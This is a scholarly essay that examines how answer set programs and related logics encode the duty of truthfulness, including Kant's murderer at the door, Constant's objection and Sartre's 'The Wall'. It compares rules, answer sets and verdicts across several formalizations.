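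Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, apply this method to puzzles that cause trouble for standard deontic logic. One of them is Plato's dilemma, in which I have promised to meet a friend for dinner but must rush my child to the hospital. In their encoding, the solver guesses for each action whether it is obligatory, forbidden or neither, and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints require the agent to do what is obligatory and not to do what is forbidden. The duties themselves are weak constraints, which appear in the *Proceedings of the 39th International Conference on Logic Programming* (2023) essentially as follows:

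```
:~ -o(help), happens(emergency). [1:3]
:~ -o(meet). [1:2]
:- do(help), do(meet).
```

The atom `o(help)` means that helping the child is obligatory, so its negation `-o(help)` carries a penalty of 1 at level 3 in an emergency. Two general weak constraints also add a penalty of 1 at level 1 for every obligation or prohibition in the answer set, which favors answer sets without unnecessary ones.

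Each action has four consistent possibilities: obligatory and done, forbidden and not done, or neither and either done or not. Two actions give sixteen combinations, and the ban on doing both removes four. Among the remaining twelve, these four are enough to see how the solver decides:

| Answer set | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping is obligatory, dinner is optional | 0 | 1 | 1 |
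| Helping is obligatory, dinner is forbidden | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dinner is obligatory, helping is optional | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing is obligatory or forbidden | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The constraint at level 3 eliminates the last two rows. The first two are equal at level 2, but the first is better at level 1, so the agent takes the child to hospital. Without the emergency, the level 3 constraint never applies, and dinner is obligatory in the only optimal answer set.

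The optimal answer set contains `-o(meet)`, so meeting the friend is no longer obligatory in it. Only the penalty at level 2 records the promise. That is more than Ganascia's program records, but Marcus would say that the promise still binds.

### Exceptions and lesser wrongs

The fence puzzle shows why it matters to keep track of violations. A cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. Hatschka and colleagues treat only the seaside fence as an exception to the ban, so it incurs no penalty. Elsewhere, any fence, even a white one, incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2, and failing to make the white fence obligatory adds another 1.

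Defenders of lying to the murderer can disagree in the same way. Constant holds that the murderer has no right to the truth, so the lie breaks no duty, like a fence by the sea. Someone who thinks the lie is wrong but the murder worse treats the lie like a white fence. Both would lie, so a program that records only the chosen act does not distinguish their views.

Hatschka and colleagues also tested their method on Pac-Man, by filtering the moves of an agent that had learned to play. In a "vegetarian" version, Pac-Man is allowed to eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. Over 1,000 games, he ate 0.001 blue ghosts per game, compared with 0.01 under an earlier filter based on a different logic. He won 90.6% of games, compared with 94.0% under the earlier filter, probably because the new rules rank eating a ghost as worse than losing. Sometimes every available move breaks a rule, for example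 when he is caught between two ghosts. Hard constraints would then rule out all his moves, but weak constraints still select one.

Weights and levels make all duties comparable, a limitation that Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge. Two duties can tie, but the program can't represent them as incomparable. Whoever assigns the numbers therefore ranks every pair of duties, including pairs that a philosopher might refuse to rank.

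Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, avoid numbers by making each duty a hard constraint that a violation switches off. They apply this to Chisholm's paradox, in which Jones ought to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact he does not go. Standard deontic logic derives both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. Gupta and colleagues write the duty to go as:

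```
-go :- not go, not -go.
```

If the program contains no information about whether Jones goes, this rule leaves it with no answer set. If the program contains the fact `-go`, the rule has no effect and only the duty not to tell the neighbours remains, so there is no longer a contradiction and nobody has to choose a weight to resolve it.

But if the solver can choose what Jones does, it accepts both the outcome where he goes and tells them and the one where he stays at home and doesn't tell them. These rules don't rank going above staying, even though going was his duty. A duty of truthfulness written this way would stop applying to anyone who lied, whether to a murderer or to a friend.

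## The categorical imperative as a consistency test

Ganascia's second program tests maxims instead of ranking wrongs. Kant wanted a criterion of right action that did not depend on anyone's values, so Ganascia removes the predicates for better, worse, just and unjust. The householder may act on any maxim that everyone could adopt. The program can still include the fact that telling the truth leads to a murder, but no rule of the test uses it. Adding the line that decided the result in the Aristotelian program, which made a lie better than a murder, would not change the result of this test.

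### The rules

Here is the test for three people, with shortened names, `me` for the householder, and the extra conditions that clingo needs. The listing leaves out the goal that Ganascia attaches to each maxim, which in this case is always to answer the question:

```
person(me). person(peter). person(paul).

maxim(me,truth) | -maxim(me,truth).
maxim(me,lie)   | -maxim(me,lie).
:- maxim(me,truth), maxim(me,lie).

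maxim(P,S) :- maxim(me,S), person(P).

untrust(P) :- maxim(P,lie).
trust(P)   :- person(P), not untrust(P).
ideal_world :- trust(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

The two disjunctions, written here with a bar, and the first constraint let the householder tell the truth, lie or do neither. The next rule universalizes whatever maxim the householder adopts by giving it to everyone.

The remaining rules concern trust. A person with a maxim of lying is untrusted, and everyone else is trusted by default. The world is ideal if at least one person can be trusted, and the last constraint removes every answer set in which the world is not ideal. A further rule, omitted here, makes people act on their maxims.

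The `ideal_world` rule above differs from the published one. Ganascia's conference paper twice prints `ideal_world :- not trust(P)`, which makes the world ideal if there is somebody one cannot trust. But he writes in the prose that in an ideal society one may trust at least one person. *Rightful Machines*, a thesis on law for autonomous machines, quotes the Kantian rules from Ganascia's journal article, but the quotation stops at `trust` and doesn't mention an ideal world, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The listing above and the results below follow his prose, except for results marked as printed.

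### Running the test

| Householder's maxim | Everyone's maxim | Whom one can trust | Result | Result as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | truth | all three | passes | fails |
| lie | lie | nobody | fails | passes |
| neither | none | all three | passes | fails |

The printed rule would let a Kantian adopt only the maxim of lying, which is the only maxim that fails under the corrected rule.

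Adopting neither maxim passes the test because nobody then lies. This option represents silence, since a householder without a maxim gives no answer. Ganascia's conclusion that one must tell the truth therefore needs both the test, which rules out lying, and the must-answer constraint from the Aristotelian program, which rules out silence. This matches Kant's essay quite well, since he limits the duty to statements that one cannot avoid, so a householder who could stay silent would not have to answer.

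The result for silence also depends on trusting people by default. If people instead had to earn trust, under the rule `trust(P) :- maxim(P,truth)`, a world of silent people would contain no trust, and adopting neither maxim would also fail the test. The test would then require even someone who was free to say nothing to tell the truth.

### Why one liar does no harm

Ganascia points out that his Kantian rules do not assume that everyone is honest. He adds a rule by which Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder. If Peter is in that situation and the householder adopts the maxim of truth, Peter becomes untrusted, but Paul and the householder remain trustworthy. The world is still ideal because an ideal world requires only one trustworthy person. The program copies only the householder's maxim to other people, so Peter's maxim applies only to him.

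Ganascia does not mention that the copying rule gives Peter the householder's maxim of truth in addition to his own maxim of lying. The constraint against adopting both maxims applies only to the householder, so the test still gives the same result. But if Peter has a question to answer, he gives two answers. The Aristotelian program allows each person only one answer, and keeping that limit here would delete the answer set in which the householder tells the truth.

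The journal version, as *Rightful Machines* quotes it, avoids this with an exception in the copying rule. In shortened form:

```
maxim(P,S) :- maxim(me,S), not maxim(P,T), S != T.
```

People now adopt the householder's maxim unless they already hold the other one, so Peter only lies. But the exception causes a worse problem. Suppose Paul already holds the maxim of telling the truth when the householder adopts the maxim of lying. Paul does not copy it and remains trustworthy. If this version also requires an ideal world, the lie passes the test because one person is still trustworthy. Under the strict rule, Paul would have acquired the maxim of lying as well, so nobody would be trustworthy and the lie would fail.

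Kant's test supposes that everyone adopts the maxim, so the strict rule is the better encoding. Under this rule, the program's prohibition on lying has no exceptions. Negation as failure appears only in the default about trust and in the final constraint, and a complete list of who holds which maxim would make it unnecessary. *Rightful Machines* observes that of Ganascia's three encodings, only the one for Constant uses defeasible reasoning.

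One trustworthy person is a very low standard for an ideal world. If Peter and Paul both lie whatever the householder does, the householder's truthfulness still makes the world ideal, because `me` is one of the three people. Elsewhere in the paper Ganascia describes a harmonious society as one where people can trust almost anyone. Current solvers can count, so one could require two trustworthy people out of three:

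```
:- #count { P : trust(P) } < 2.
```

But the householder's maxim of truth now fails if Peter and Paul lie, although nothing is wrong with the maxim, because the constraint evaluates the whole society and not just what the maxim contributes to it.

### Where the contradiction comes from

Without the last line of the program, all three options pass. "Everyone lies" is a consistent set of atoms, so a solver accepts it. The philosopher Thomas Powers had warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) that a consistency test for maxims may be vacuous because it might forbid only the obviously contradictory ones.

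In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three views of how the categorical imperative works. On the first, a machine deduces actions from facts and checks only for consistency. The second adds commonsense reasoning with a nonmonotonic logic. The third treats ethical deliberation like belief revision, in which a person adjusts existing beliefs to accommodate a new one. Ganascia's program fits the second view, and its commonsense part consists of the trust rules.

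The rule for `untrust` is a factual claim that nobody trusts someone who has adopted a maxim of lying, while the constraint on the ideal world is a value judgment that a society without trust is unacceptable. Ganascia rightly calls such a society a nightmare, but it is not contradictory. In the *Groundwork*, Kant objected to false promises because they would be useless to the person making one if everyone made them.

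A small change brings the program closer to that argument. Replace the last two lines with these, which are not Ganascia's:

```
lie_works :- trust(P).
:- maxim(me,lie), not lie_works.
```

A lie now works only while someone is still trusted, and the constraint removes answer sets in which the householder adopts a maxim that cannot work. The results for the three options are unchanged. Other people's lies can no longer make the householder's truthful maxim fail, and the program no longer has to define what kind of society is acceptable. The programmer must still assume that universal lying destroys trust.

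*Rightful Machines* argues that Ganascia puts the categorical imperative in consequentialist terms and that his answer sets merely reflect choices he made while encoding it. The first objection seems too strong. The program derives what would follow if everyone lied, as Kant's test requires, and the murder that would actually follow from telling the truth does not affect the result. The second is harder to answer, since Ganascia chose the axiom that makes the lie fail the test.

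### Adding a hearer

The Kantian program represents telling the truth and lying, but not the hearer. Ganascia leaves the hearer out deliberately. He says that for Kant a speech act is public, whereas for Constant it is communication between two people, so only the Constant program includes a hearer. Kant did hold that the duty of truthfulness is the same towards everyone, but this was his answer to Constant. Leaving out the hearer builds that answer into the test, because the householder cannot express the maxim "lie to murderers".

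The following variation adds two kinds of hearer, murderers and others. It is not Ganascia's program, and its results come from working through the rules by hand. Here `trust(P,H)` means that hearers of kind H can trust P, and the householder now chooses a maxim for each kind.

```
hearer(murderer). hearer(other).
maxim(P,H,S) :- maxim(me,H,S), person(P).
untrust(P,H) :- maxim(P,H,lie).
trust(P,H)   :- person(P), hearer(H), not untrust(P,H).
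ideal_world  :- trust(P,other).
:- not ideal_world.
```

| Householder's maxims | Murderers can trust | Others can trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth to everyone | all three | all three | passes |
| lie to everyone | nobody | nobody | fails |
| lie to murderers, truth to others | nobody | all three | passes |

If everyone lied to murderers, other people could still trust one another. A maxim of lying to murderers would therefore pass the test even if an ideal world required every ordinary hearer to be able to trust every speaker. The test would no longer yield Kant's verdict that such lies are wrong, although the maxim is universalized as strictly as before.

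One can get his verdict back by changing a single rule:

```
untrust(P,H) :- maxim(P,K,lie), hearer(H).
```

Now a lie to any kind of hearer makes everyone distrust the speaker, and lying to murderers fails the test. This resembles Kant's claim in the essay that a lie makes declarations in general lose credit. The dispute between Kant and Constant is now only about whether `untrust` depends on the kind of hearer. The first version is more plausible as a claim about people, since few of us would refuse to lend money to a neighbour because he once lied to a murderer to save a friend.

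The variation does not represent whether the murderer believes the lie. It therefore permits the lie even if he announces his purpose, whereas on Korsgaard's reading the lie then fails because he would expect it. She also applies Kant's publicity criterion, under which a maxim fails if announcing it in advance would defeat its purpose. Lying to murderers passes this test because, even after such an announcement, a murderer who thinks the householder has not recognized him would still believe the answer.

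Her argument depends on how the circumstance is worded. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* distinguishes objective from subjectivized maxims, roughly "lie to murderers" and "lie to people I believe to be murderers", and argues that the objective form fits Kant's project better because it embodies a person's values. A murderer in disguise would still expect the truth if everyone followed the subjectivized maxim, but if everyone somehow followed the objective one to the letter, he would expect lies from everybody, disguised or not. In the variation above, `murderer` is objective, and the program has no atoms for beliefs.

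Adding circumstances to a maxim also helps people with worse motives. If one replaces `murderer` with `customer`, the program permits a shopkeeper to lie to every customer, because people can still trust each other outside shops. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, discusses this as the tailoring objection, using the example of a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. The maxim passes because so few people can act on it. One can reply that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but then somebody has to specify in the program which circumstances are relevant.

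### Proving that a maxim defeats itself

Singh's system does not use an ideal world. It tests whether a maxim would still achieve its goal if everyone acted on it, which is Korsgaard's reading of the Formula of Universal Law. A maxim consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G, and the main definitions are:

- A person wills the maxim if they do A in every possible world where C holds.
- The maxim is effective for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills it.
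- The maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it.

Singh added an axiom that prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. Singh wrote this in about 100 lines on top of an existing deontic logic, in which obligations are relative to circumstances, and used the theorem prover Isabelle to find and check the proofs. The axiom had to be limited to well-formed maxims because the logic becomes inconsistent if it also covers maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

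To prove that lying is wrong, Singh adds a "convention of trust", under which nobody believes a certain falsehood if everyone utters it. A lie fails because its goal requires someone to believe it. A joke may be just as false, but its goal does not require belief, and the system proves it permissible. Ganascia's maxims have goals too, but his rule for `untrust` applies to a lie whatever its goal, so someone who tells a joke encoded as a lie would also lose trust.

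Singh's system also proves that lying to the murderer is permissible. For this proof, Singh formalized Korsgaard's assumptions about what the murderer believes and expects, but according to a comment in the code, they are too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof does not use them. The result matches Korsgaard's conclusion but does not confirm her explanation that the lie is permissible because the murderer hides his purpose.

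Singh presents the deontic logic as an answer to Powers's call for nonmonotonic reasoning, because it lets obligations change with the context. ASP is nonmonotonic in a somewhat different sense, since adding a premise can remove a conclusion. In the deontic logic, an obligation that holds in one context may not hold in a more specific one, but a theorem that Isabelle has proved remains a theorem when one adds premises.

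Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds another logic for the same reading and does use negation as failure: if one cannot prove a maxim permissible, it is not permissible. In the main example, Karli wants to get money for travel by falsely promising Jan to repay it. The logic turns her maxim into the universal law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Three background facts complete the argument:

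1. Somebody else also wills to have travel money.
2. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the universal law, the other person in the first fact makes a false promise. The third fact then implies that nobody believes promises, so Karli's promise cannot get her the money, given the second fact. But by acting on her maxim, she wills that her promise will get her the money. She therefore wills both that her promise is a means to the money and that it isn't, which is a contradiction in a stricter sense than Ganascia's missing ideal world. Without the third fact, the contradiction cannot arise, and the logic permits the false promise.

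The third fact is also much too strong. Taken literally, it means that one false promise anywhere destroys belief in all promises, so in a world with a single cheat, Karli could not permissibly borrow money even with an honest promise. Ganascia's program errs in the other direction, since its ideal world can survive any number of liars as long as one honest person is left. Olson acknowledges the difficulty and cites Powers, who argues that practices such as promising survive occasional failures. The quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this, so Olson plans to add "few" and "most".

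Olson leaves all circumstances out of maxims, partly to prevent tailoring. The universalizing step also replaces the person one acts on with "someone", so the maxim "I will lie to Bill to keep Sara safe" becomes the law that everyone who wills a person's safety lies to someone. If Bill is the murderer at the door, a case Olson does not discuss, the law oddly omits the fact that he is a murderer, much as Ganascia's program omits the hearer.

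Even without circumstances, a programmer can change the verdict by redescribing the act. Olson's logic forbids Karli to murder a rival candidate for a job, because somebody else who wanted the job would then murder her. The logic may permit the murder if the programmer describes it, truthfully, as destroying a collection of cells. Olson concludes that finding the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

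## A duty of truth with exceptions

Ganascia's third program again takes the hearer into account, which his Kantian program did not. He wrote it because he thought many people would reject the Kantian conclusion that one has to denounce a friend one has sheltered. It encodes Constant's position as a general principle that one must tell the truth and a more specific principle that one need not tell it to somebody who doesn't deserve it. The specific principle takes precedence where it applies.

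### The rules for Constant

With shortened names, and a condition `hearer(H)` that clingo needs, the program is:

```
principle(truth,H) :- hearer(H), not undeserving(H).
principle(lie,H)   :- undeserving(H).
undeserving(H)     :- worst(truth(H),C), worse(C,lie(H)).
act(S,H)           :- principle(S,H).
```

Here `truth(H)` stands for telling H the truth and `lie(H)` for lying to H. A hearer is undeserving if the worst consequence of telling them the truth is worse than lying to them. The householder lies to undeserving hearers and tells everyone else the truth. Apart from these principles, Ganascia changes only the Aristotelian program's rule for acting, so the rules for worst consequences and the default rankings presumably carry over.

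Suppose a murderer and a neighbour both ask where the friend is, and only the truthful answer to the murderer leads to a murder. One can then work out the result by hand:

1. Telling the murderer the truth has two consequences, the truthful act itself and the murder. The murder is the worse of the two.
2. By default, murder is worse than anything unless the program shows it to be better. It is therefore worse than the lie.
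3. The murderer is undeserving, so the principle of lying applies to him and the principle of truth does not.
4. The worst consequence of telling the neighbour the truth is the truthful act itself, and no rule makes that worse than a lie. The householder tells the neighbour the truth.

The rules here have only one answer set, because none of them depends on itself through `not`. Ganascia describes several answer sets, all containing the lie, perhaps because his program still includes the old rules for just and unjust acts. Each hearer triggers exactly one principle, so the program does not need the constraints that made the Aristotelian agent give exactly one answer.

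Ganascia adds that if the householder doesn't know where the friend is, he has no obligation to lie and should just say what he knows. The programmer can represent this case by leaving out the fact that telling the truth leads to murder, since answering "I don't know" would not help the murderer find the friend.

### The ranking behind the lie

Ganascia points out that the program selects the lie even though nothing in it specifies that lying is better than denouncing someone. This is literally true, since the program lacks the line `better(lie,murder)` that decided the Aristotelian case. But the rule for `undeserving` still requires the murder to be worse than the lie, and this comes from the default ranking of murder. Without that default, the householder would tell the murderer the truth.

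The defaults also make the lie worse than the murder, which is why the Aristotelian program could not decide between them. Constant's program decides because its rule checks the ranking in one direction only. One could just as well check the other direction, with these rules, which are not Ganascia's:

```
principle(truth,H) :- deserving(H).
principle(lie,H)   :- hearer(H), not deserving(H).
deserving(H)       :- worst(truth(H),C), worse(lie(H),C).
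```

A hearer now deserves the truth if lying to them is worse than the worst consequence of telling it. The defaults make the lie worse than the murder, so the murderer deserves the truth and the householder gives his friend away. The householder still tells the neighbour the truth.

A more careful rule would check both directions and take away the hearer's claim to the truth only if the murder is worse than the lie and the lie is not worse than the murder. Ganascia's own rule for finding worst consequences makes this kind of two-way comparison. The results for the murderer are:

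| When the householder lies | With the defaults alone | With `better(lie,murder)` added |
|---|---|---|
| If the murder is worse than the lie (Ganascia) | lie | lie |
| Unless the lie is worse than the murder | truth | lie |
| If the murder is worse and the lie is not | truth | lie |

All three versions agree once the program includes a rule that lying is better than murder. Without that rule, the householder's answer depends on which way the programmer wrote the comparison. One could defend Ganascia's version as a view about ties, on which a hearer is not owed the truth whenever the harm is at least as bad as the lie. But that is also a value judgment, and he doesn't argue for it.

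### Deserving the truth and having a right to it

Constant's own premise, as Kant quotes it, is that no one has a right to a truth that harms others. It mentions harm but does not compare the harm with the lie. A program closer to his words would be:

```
no_right(H) :- consequence(truth(H),C), harms(C,Q), Q != H.
```

A hearer H has no right to the truth if telling it has a consequence that harms somebody else, Q. This version would justify Ganascia's claim, because the programmer only has to list which consequences harm whom, without ranking lies against murders.

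The rule excuses far too many lies. If a witness's honest testimony would send a thief to prison, the truth harms the thief, so the court has no right to it. Constant can hardly have wanted that. To avoid this result, the program has to count only some harms, such as wrongful or serious ones, and the programmer again has to supply values. Ganascia's comparison with the lie is one way to do this, though Constant doesn't propose it.

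Ganascia's program also makes lying the only thing the householder can do. On Constant's argument, the householder may lie but may also tell the truth. To represent a permission, the program would need to allow both answers when the hearer is undeserving:

```
1 { act(truth,H) ; act(lie,H) } 1 :- undeserving(H).
```

There would then be one answer set with the lie and one with the truth.

Finally, saying that a hearer does not "deserve" the truth suggests that the hearer has done something wrong, which the program does not check. Suppose the friend's sister asks where he is while the murderer is listening. A truthful answer would lead to a murder, so the program classes her as undeserving, although she is innocent. Constant's word "right" fits this case better, since a person can lack a right to some information without being at fault.

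### What makes a statement a lie

In all three of Ganascia's programs, `lie` is only a label on an action. The programs contain neither the householder's words nor his beliefs about them, so they can't represent Kant's case of the friend who slips out unnoticed.

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define lying in a logic with three operators. For a speaker a, a hearer b and a sentence σ, B_a σ means that a believes σ, I_a σ means that a intends σ to hold, and C_ab σ means that a communicates σ to b. A lie is then:

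LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

Sakama and colleagues use Mahon's definition of lying, in which the speaker communicates σ, believes that σ is false, and intends the hearer to believe σ. The definition doesn't require σ to be false, so a lie can be true.

The same operators distinguish lying from other ways of dealing with a question:

| Act | What a communicates | What a believes | What a intends |
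|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional sincere communication | σ | σ is true | b believes σ |
| Lie | σ | σ is false | b believes σ |
| Bullshit | σ | neither | possibly that b believes σ |
| Withholding information | nothing about σ | σ is true | b does not believe σ |

"Bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk that shows no concern for the truth. A householder who has no idea where the friend is and sends the murderer to the market is bullshitting, not lying. One who knows and stays silent is withholding information, which is not lying either. Sakama and colleagues think it is not immoral to withhold the location of one's valuables from a robber.

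A statement is a lie if any part of it is a lie. For example, if the householder says that the friend arrived this morning and left at noon, and he believes the first part is true but the second is false, the whole statement is a lie.

Mahon's definition has trouble with cases in which the speaker can't expect the hearer to believe the statement. Suppose a crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells the agent that the organization has no informants. The agent knows this is false, so the boss can't intend him to believe it. He can only intend the agent to think that the boss believes it. A second definition covers such cases by replacing I_a B_b σ with I_a B_b B_a σ, so that the speaker is deceiving the hearer about the speaker's own beliefs.

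Sakama and colleagues also define lies with an objective, which a speaker tells in order to produce some further belief. A woman who tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove may not care whether he believes she is cooking, as long as he believes she can't talk. The householder's lie is probably of this kind, because he wants the murderer to think that the house isn't worth searching.

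These definitions classify statements but do not determine which ones are permissible. Sakama and colleagues also acknowledge that their logic cannot express expectations, promises or obligations. The logic therefore cannot represent Wood's distinction between a declaration, which others are entitled to rely on, and an untruth told to someone with no such entitlement.

### Pablo's two lies

*Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025), slides from a Grenoble workshop, adds belief to an ASP program about lying. The example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), set in the Spanish Civil War. The fascist Falangists want the anarchist Pablo Ibbieta to give up his comrade Ramon Gris. Pablo thinks Ramon is staying at the family home, but Ramon is in the cemetery. In the slides' version, Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false, and Ramon is safe.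 Under further pressure, Pablo says that Ramon is in the cemetery. He means this as a lie, but it is true, and the Falangists find Ramon and kill him.

A longer paper followed in October 2026. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, explained the rules in more detail and changed some of the verdicts. Both versions classify a statement by whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true:

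| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| The speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

"Madrid" is an objective lie and "cemetery" is an erroneous one. The slides add two moral features: whether the speaker's motive is benevolent and whether the outcome is beneficial. Both of Pablo's lies have a benevolent motive, but only the Madrid lie has a beneficial outcome. The moral rules in the 2026 paper use outcomes but not motives.

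This classification sets a weaker condition for lying than Mahon's definition does. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a joke would count as dishonest. The program also treats anything the speaker does not believe as something they believe to be false. A householder who makes a wild guess therefore counts as a liar, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't represent bullshit.

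### Expected and actual consequences

The 2026 program has two belief bases, one with what Pablo believes and one with the real state of the world. The same causal rules apply to both. Simplified to this story, the ones that matter most are:

```
check(L) :- say(L), credible(L).
kill     :- check(L), at(L).
escaped  :- check(madrid), evade.
harm     :- check(L), not at(L), not escaped.
```

If Pablo names a place that the Falangists find credible, they check it. They kill Ramon if he is there. If he isn't, they harm Pablo for lying, unless Pablo has escaped while they travelled to Madrid. Pablo chooses exactly one reply or silence, as in the choice rule for truth and lying.

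Pablo believes that Ramon is at the family's house and that the Falangists would find any of the three places credible. In reality, Ramon is in the cemetery and they would not believe that he is in Madrid. Icard and colleagues assign a utility of −4 to a killing and −3 to harm. The total for a situation S under a belief base B is the sum over its consequences ε:

TotalUtility(S, B) = Σ utility(ε)

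The following totals come from applying the rules by hand. They assume that refusing to answer and giving an unbelievable answer each lead to harm, since the paper lists both among the reasons the Falangists harm people.

| Pablo's reply | What Pablo expects | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Madrid", followed by escape if possible | 0 | −3 |
| "Cemetery" | −3 | −4 |
| "Family's house" (honest) | −4 | −3 |
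| Silence | −3 | −3 |

Pablo's honest reply would have saved Ramon, because Pablo is wrong about where Ramon is. Expected and actual consequences favour different replies here, so each moral theory has to specify which it uses.

### The verdicts

The program evaluates the replies under three kinds of theory. Deontologism forbids any reply that breaks a maxim, such as the maxim not to lie. Consequentialism permits only the replies with the highest total utility, based on expected consequences in one version and actual consequences in the other.

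"Principialism" is the name Icard and colleagues give to a relaxed deontologism in which the duty not to lie has exceptions. They formalize two exceptions:

- The hostility exception permits a lie to a hearer who doesn't deserve the truth. In 2025 this meant someone hostile. In 2026 the fact `murderer(q)` about the hearer q decides it.
- The comparison exception permits a lie that does better than honesty. In 2025 the hearer also had to be undeserving. The 2026 version drops that condition and compares only the consequences that Pablo expects.

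Ganascia's rule for Constant ran these two ideas together, since it used a comparison of consequences to decide what the hearer deserved.

The 2025 slides and the 2026 paper reach these verdicts, where "yes" means that the lie is permissible:

| Theory | Madrid, 2025 | Cemetery, 2025 | Madrid, 2026 | Cemetery, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | no | no | no | no |
| Principialism, hostility exception | yes | yes | yes | yes |
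| Principialism, comparison exception | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Consequentialism, expected | yes | no | yes | no |
| Consequentialism, actual | no | no | yes | no |

Two verdicts changed, including the one on the cemetery lie. In 2025 the comparison exception did not cover this lie because it did no better than honesty. That was true of the actual outcome, but Pablo expected the lie to do better. In 2026 the program compares the outcomes he expected, so the lie becomes permissible.

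The other change is to the actual-consequence verdict on the Madrid lie. In 2025, Icard and colleagues added up the consequences of both lies, so the Madrid lie shared the blame for a death that followed only from the cemetery lie. The 2026 program evaluates each decision separately, which seems fairer.

A third verdict stayed the same, but the reason for it changed. In the slides, the cemetery lie fails under expected consequentialism because Ramon dies, though Pablo had no reason to expect this. In the 2026 paper, it fails because Pablo expects the Falangists to find the cemetery empty and harm him, whereas the Madrid lie would give him a chance to escape.

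### A friend with a motive to kill

Icard and colleagues also run the 2026 program on two variants, changing facts but no rules. In one, the Falangists really would find Madrid credible. Icard and colleagues say that the two lies then differ under expected consequentialism, with Madrid as the best choice. But Pablo already believed that Madrid was credible, so his expected utilities don't change. The added fact changes only the actual consequences, raising the utility of Madrid followed by escape from −3 to 0.

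In the other variant, the person asking is a good friend of Pablo's who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. The program no longer contains `murderer(q)`, although the friend would still kill Ramon if he found him. Pablo lies and says "cemetery". The hostility exception no longer applies, so the lie is impermissible under that rule, but the comparison exception still permits it because Pablo expects honesty to have worse consequences.

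Icard and colleagues take this to mark the boundary between Constant's criterion and one based on consequences. They read Constant as holding that people lose the right to the truth by intending murder. But the friend in this variant does intend to kill Ramon, or is at least ready to, although he lacks a murderer's character. On Constant's own wording, he has no right to the truth either, because the truth would harm Ramon. The variant therefore distinguishes two rules in the program, but Constant would probably permit the lie in both versions of the story.

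Pablo may not tell the friend the truth in this variant either, because both forms of principialism in the 2026 paper also include a principle against any reply that the speaker expects to lead to a killing. Under the hostility exception, he may not lie to the friend, so he has to stay silent.

### What the utilities decide

The comparison exception permits the cemetery lie because Pablo expects −3 from it and −4 from honesty. If harm to Pablo were as bad as Ramon's death, the two replies would tie, and the lie would become impermissible because the rule requires it to do strictly better. The verdict thus depends on the judgment that Ramon's death is worse than whatever the Falangists do to Pablo, a judgment the program receives as two numbers.

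The exception also compares the lie only with the honest reply. If silence scores −3 for Pablo, as assumed above, it does as well as the cemetery lie without deceiving anybody. Someone who thinks lying needs a special justification would want the program to compare the lie with silence too.

Icard and colleagues give lying itself no negative utility. They recognize that some consequentialists would, because on views like G. E. Moore's, knowledge is valuable in itself, but they consider the badness of a lie negligible next to a death. With their numbers, however, even a penalty of 1 for lying changes two verdicts. The expected utility of the cemetery lie drops to −4, which ties with honesty, so the lie loses its exception. The actual utility of the Madrid lie drops to −4, below honesty and silence at −3, so it is no longer permissible under actual consequentialism.

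Using −400 and −300 instead would protect the cemetery lie from such a small penalty. It would not protect the Madrid lie, which is tied with honesty and silence in the actual consequences, so any penalty makes it worse than both.

### Pablo and Kant's householder

Pablo's cemetery lie closely resembles the one in Kant's story, where the friend slips out and the householder's lie sends the murderer into the friend's path. In the terms of the 2025 and 2026 models, the householder's lie is an erroneous lie, and the honest answer he could have given is an erroneous truth.

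Under the program's deontologism, the cemetery lie is impermissible, as it would be for Kant, but for different reasons. In 2026, Icard and colleagues add a second maxim, against enabling a killing, to show how two absolute duties can conflict. Pablo expects his honest reply to get Ramon killed, so that reply seems to break the second maxim, while both lies break the maxim against lying. Only silence breaks neither. If Pablo had to answer, as Kant assumes the householder does, every reply would be impermissible. Kant's essay has no such conflict because he regards the harm that follows from a truthful answer as an accident, not the speaker's deed.

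Kant also holds only the liar responsible for a death that follows from the answer. None of the theories in the program draws this distinction. Actual consequentialism would condemn an honest reply that got Ramon killed just as it condemns the cemetery lie. The 2026 model already has the atoms for a rule closer to Kant, although Icard and colleagues don't include one. In simplified form:

```
answerable(S) :- dishonest(S), really_kills(S).
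```

The condition `dishonest(S)` depends on Pablo's beliefs, while `really_kills(S)` depends on the actual world. Under this rule, Pablo is answerable for Ramon's death after the cemetery lie, even though he was trying to send the Falangists to the wrong place. He would not be answerable if he had told the truth as he saw it and Ramon had been at the family's house.

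## The event calculus: actions, facts and time

In Ganascia's programs, a single fact makes the murder a consequence of telling the truth, and no rules represent the steps between the answer at the door and the death. If the friend has slipped out, the murderer can't find him in the house, but the program doesn't represent where the friend is, so the programmer has to notice that the fact no longer holds and delete it.

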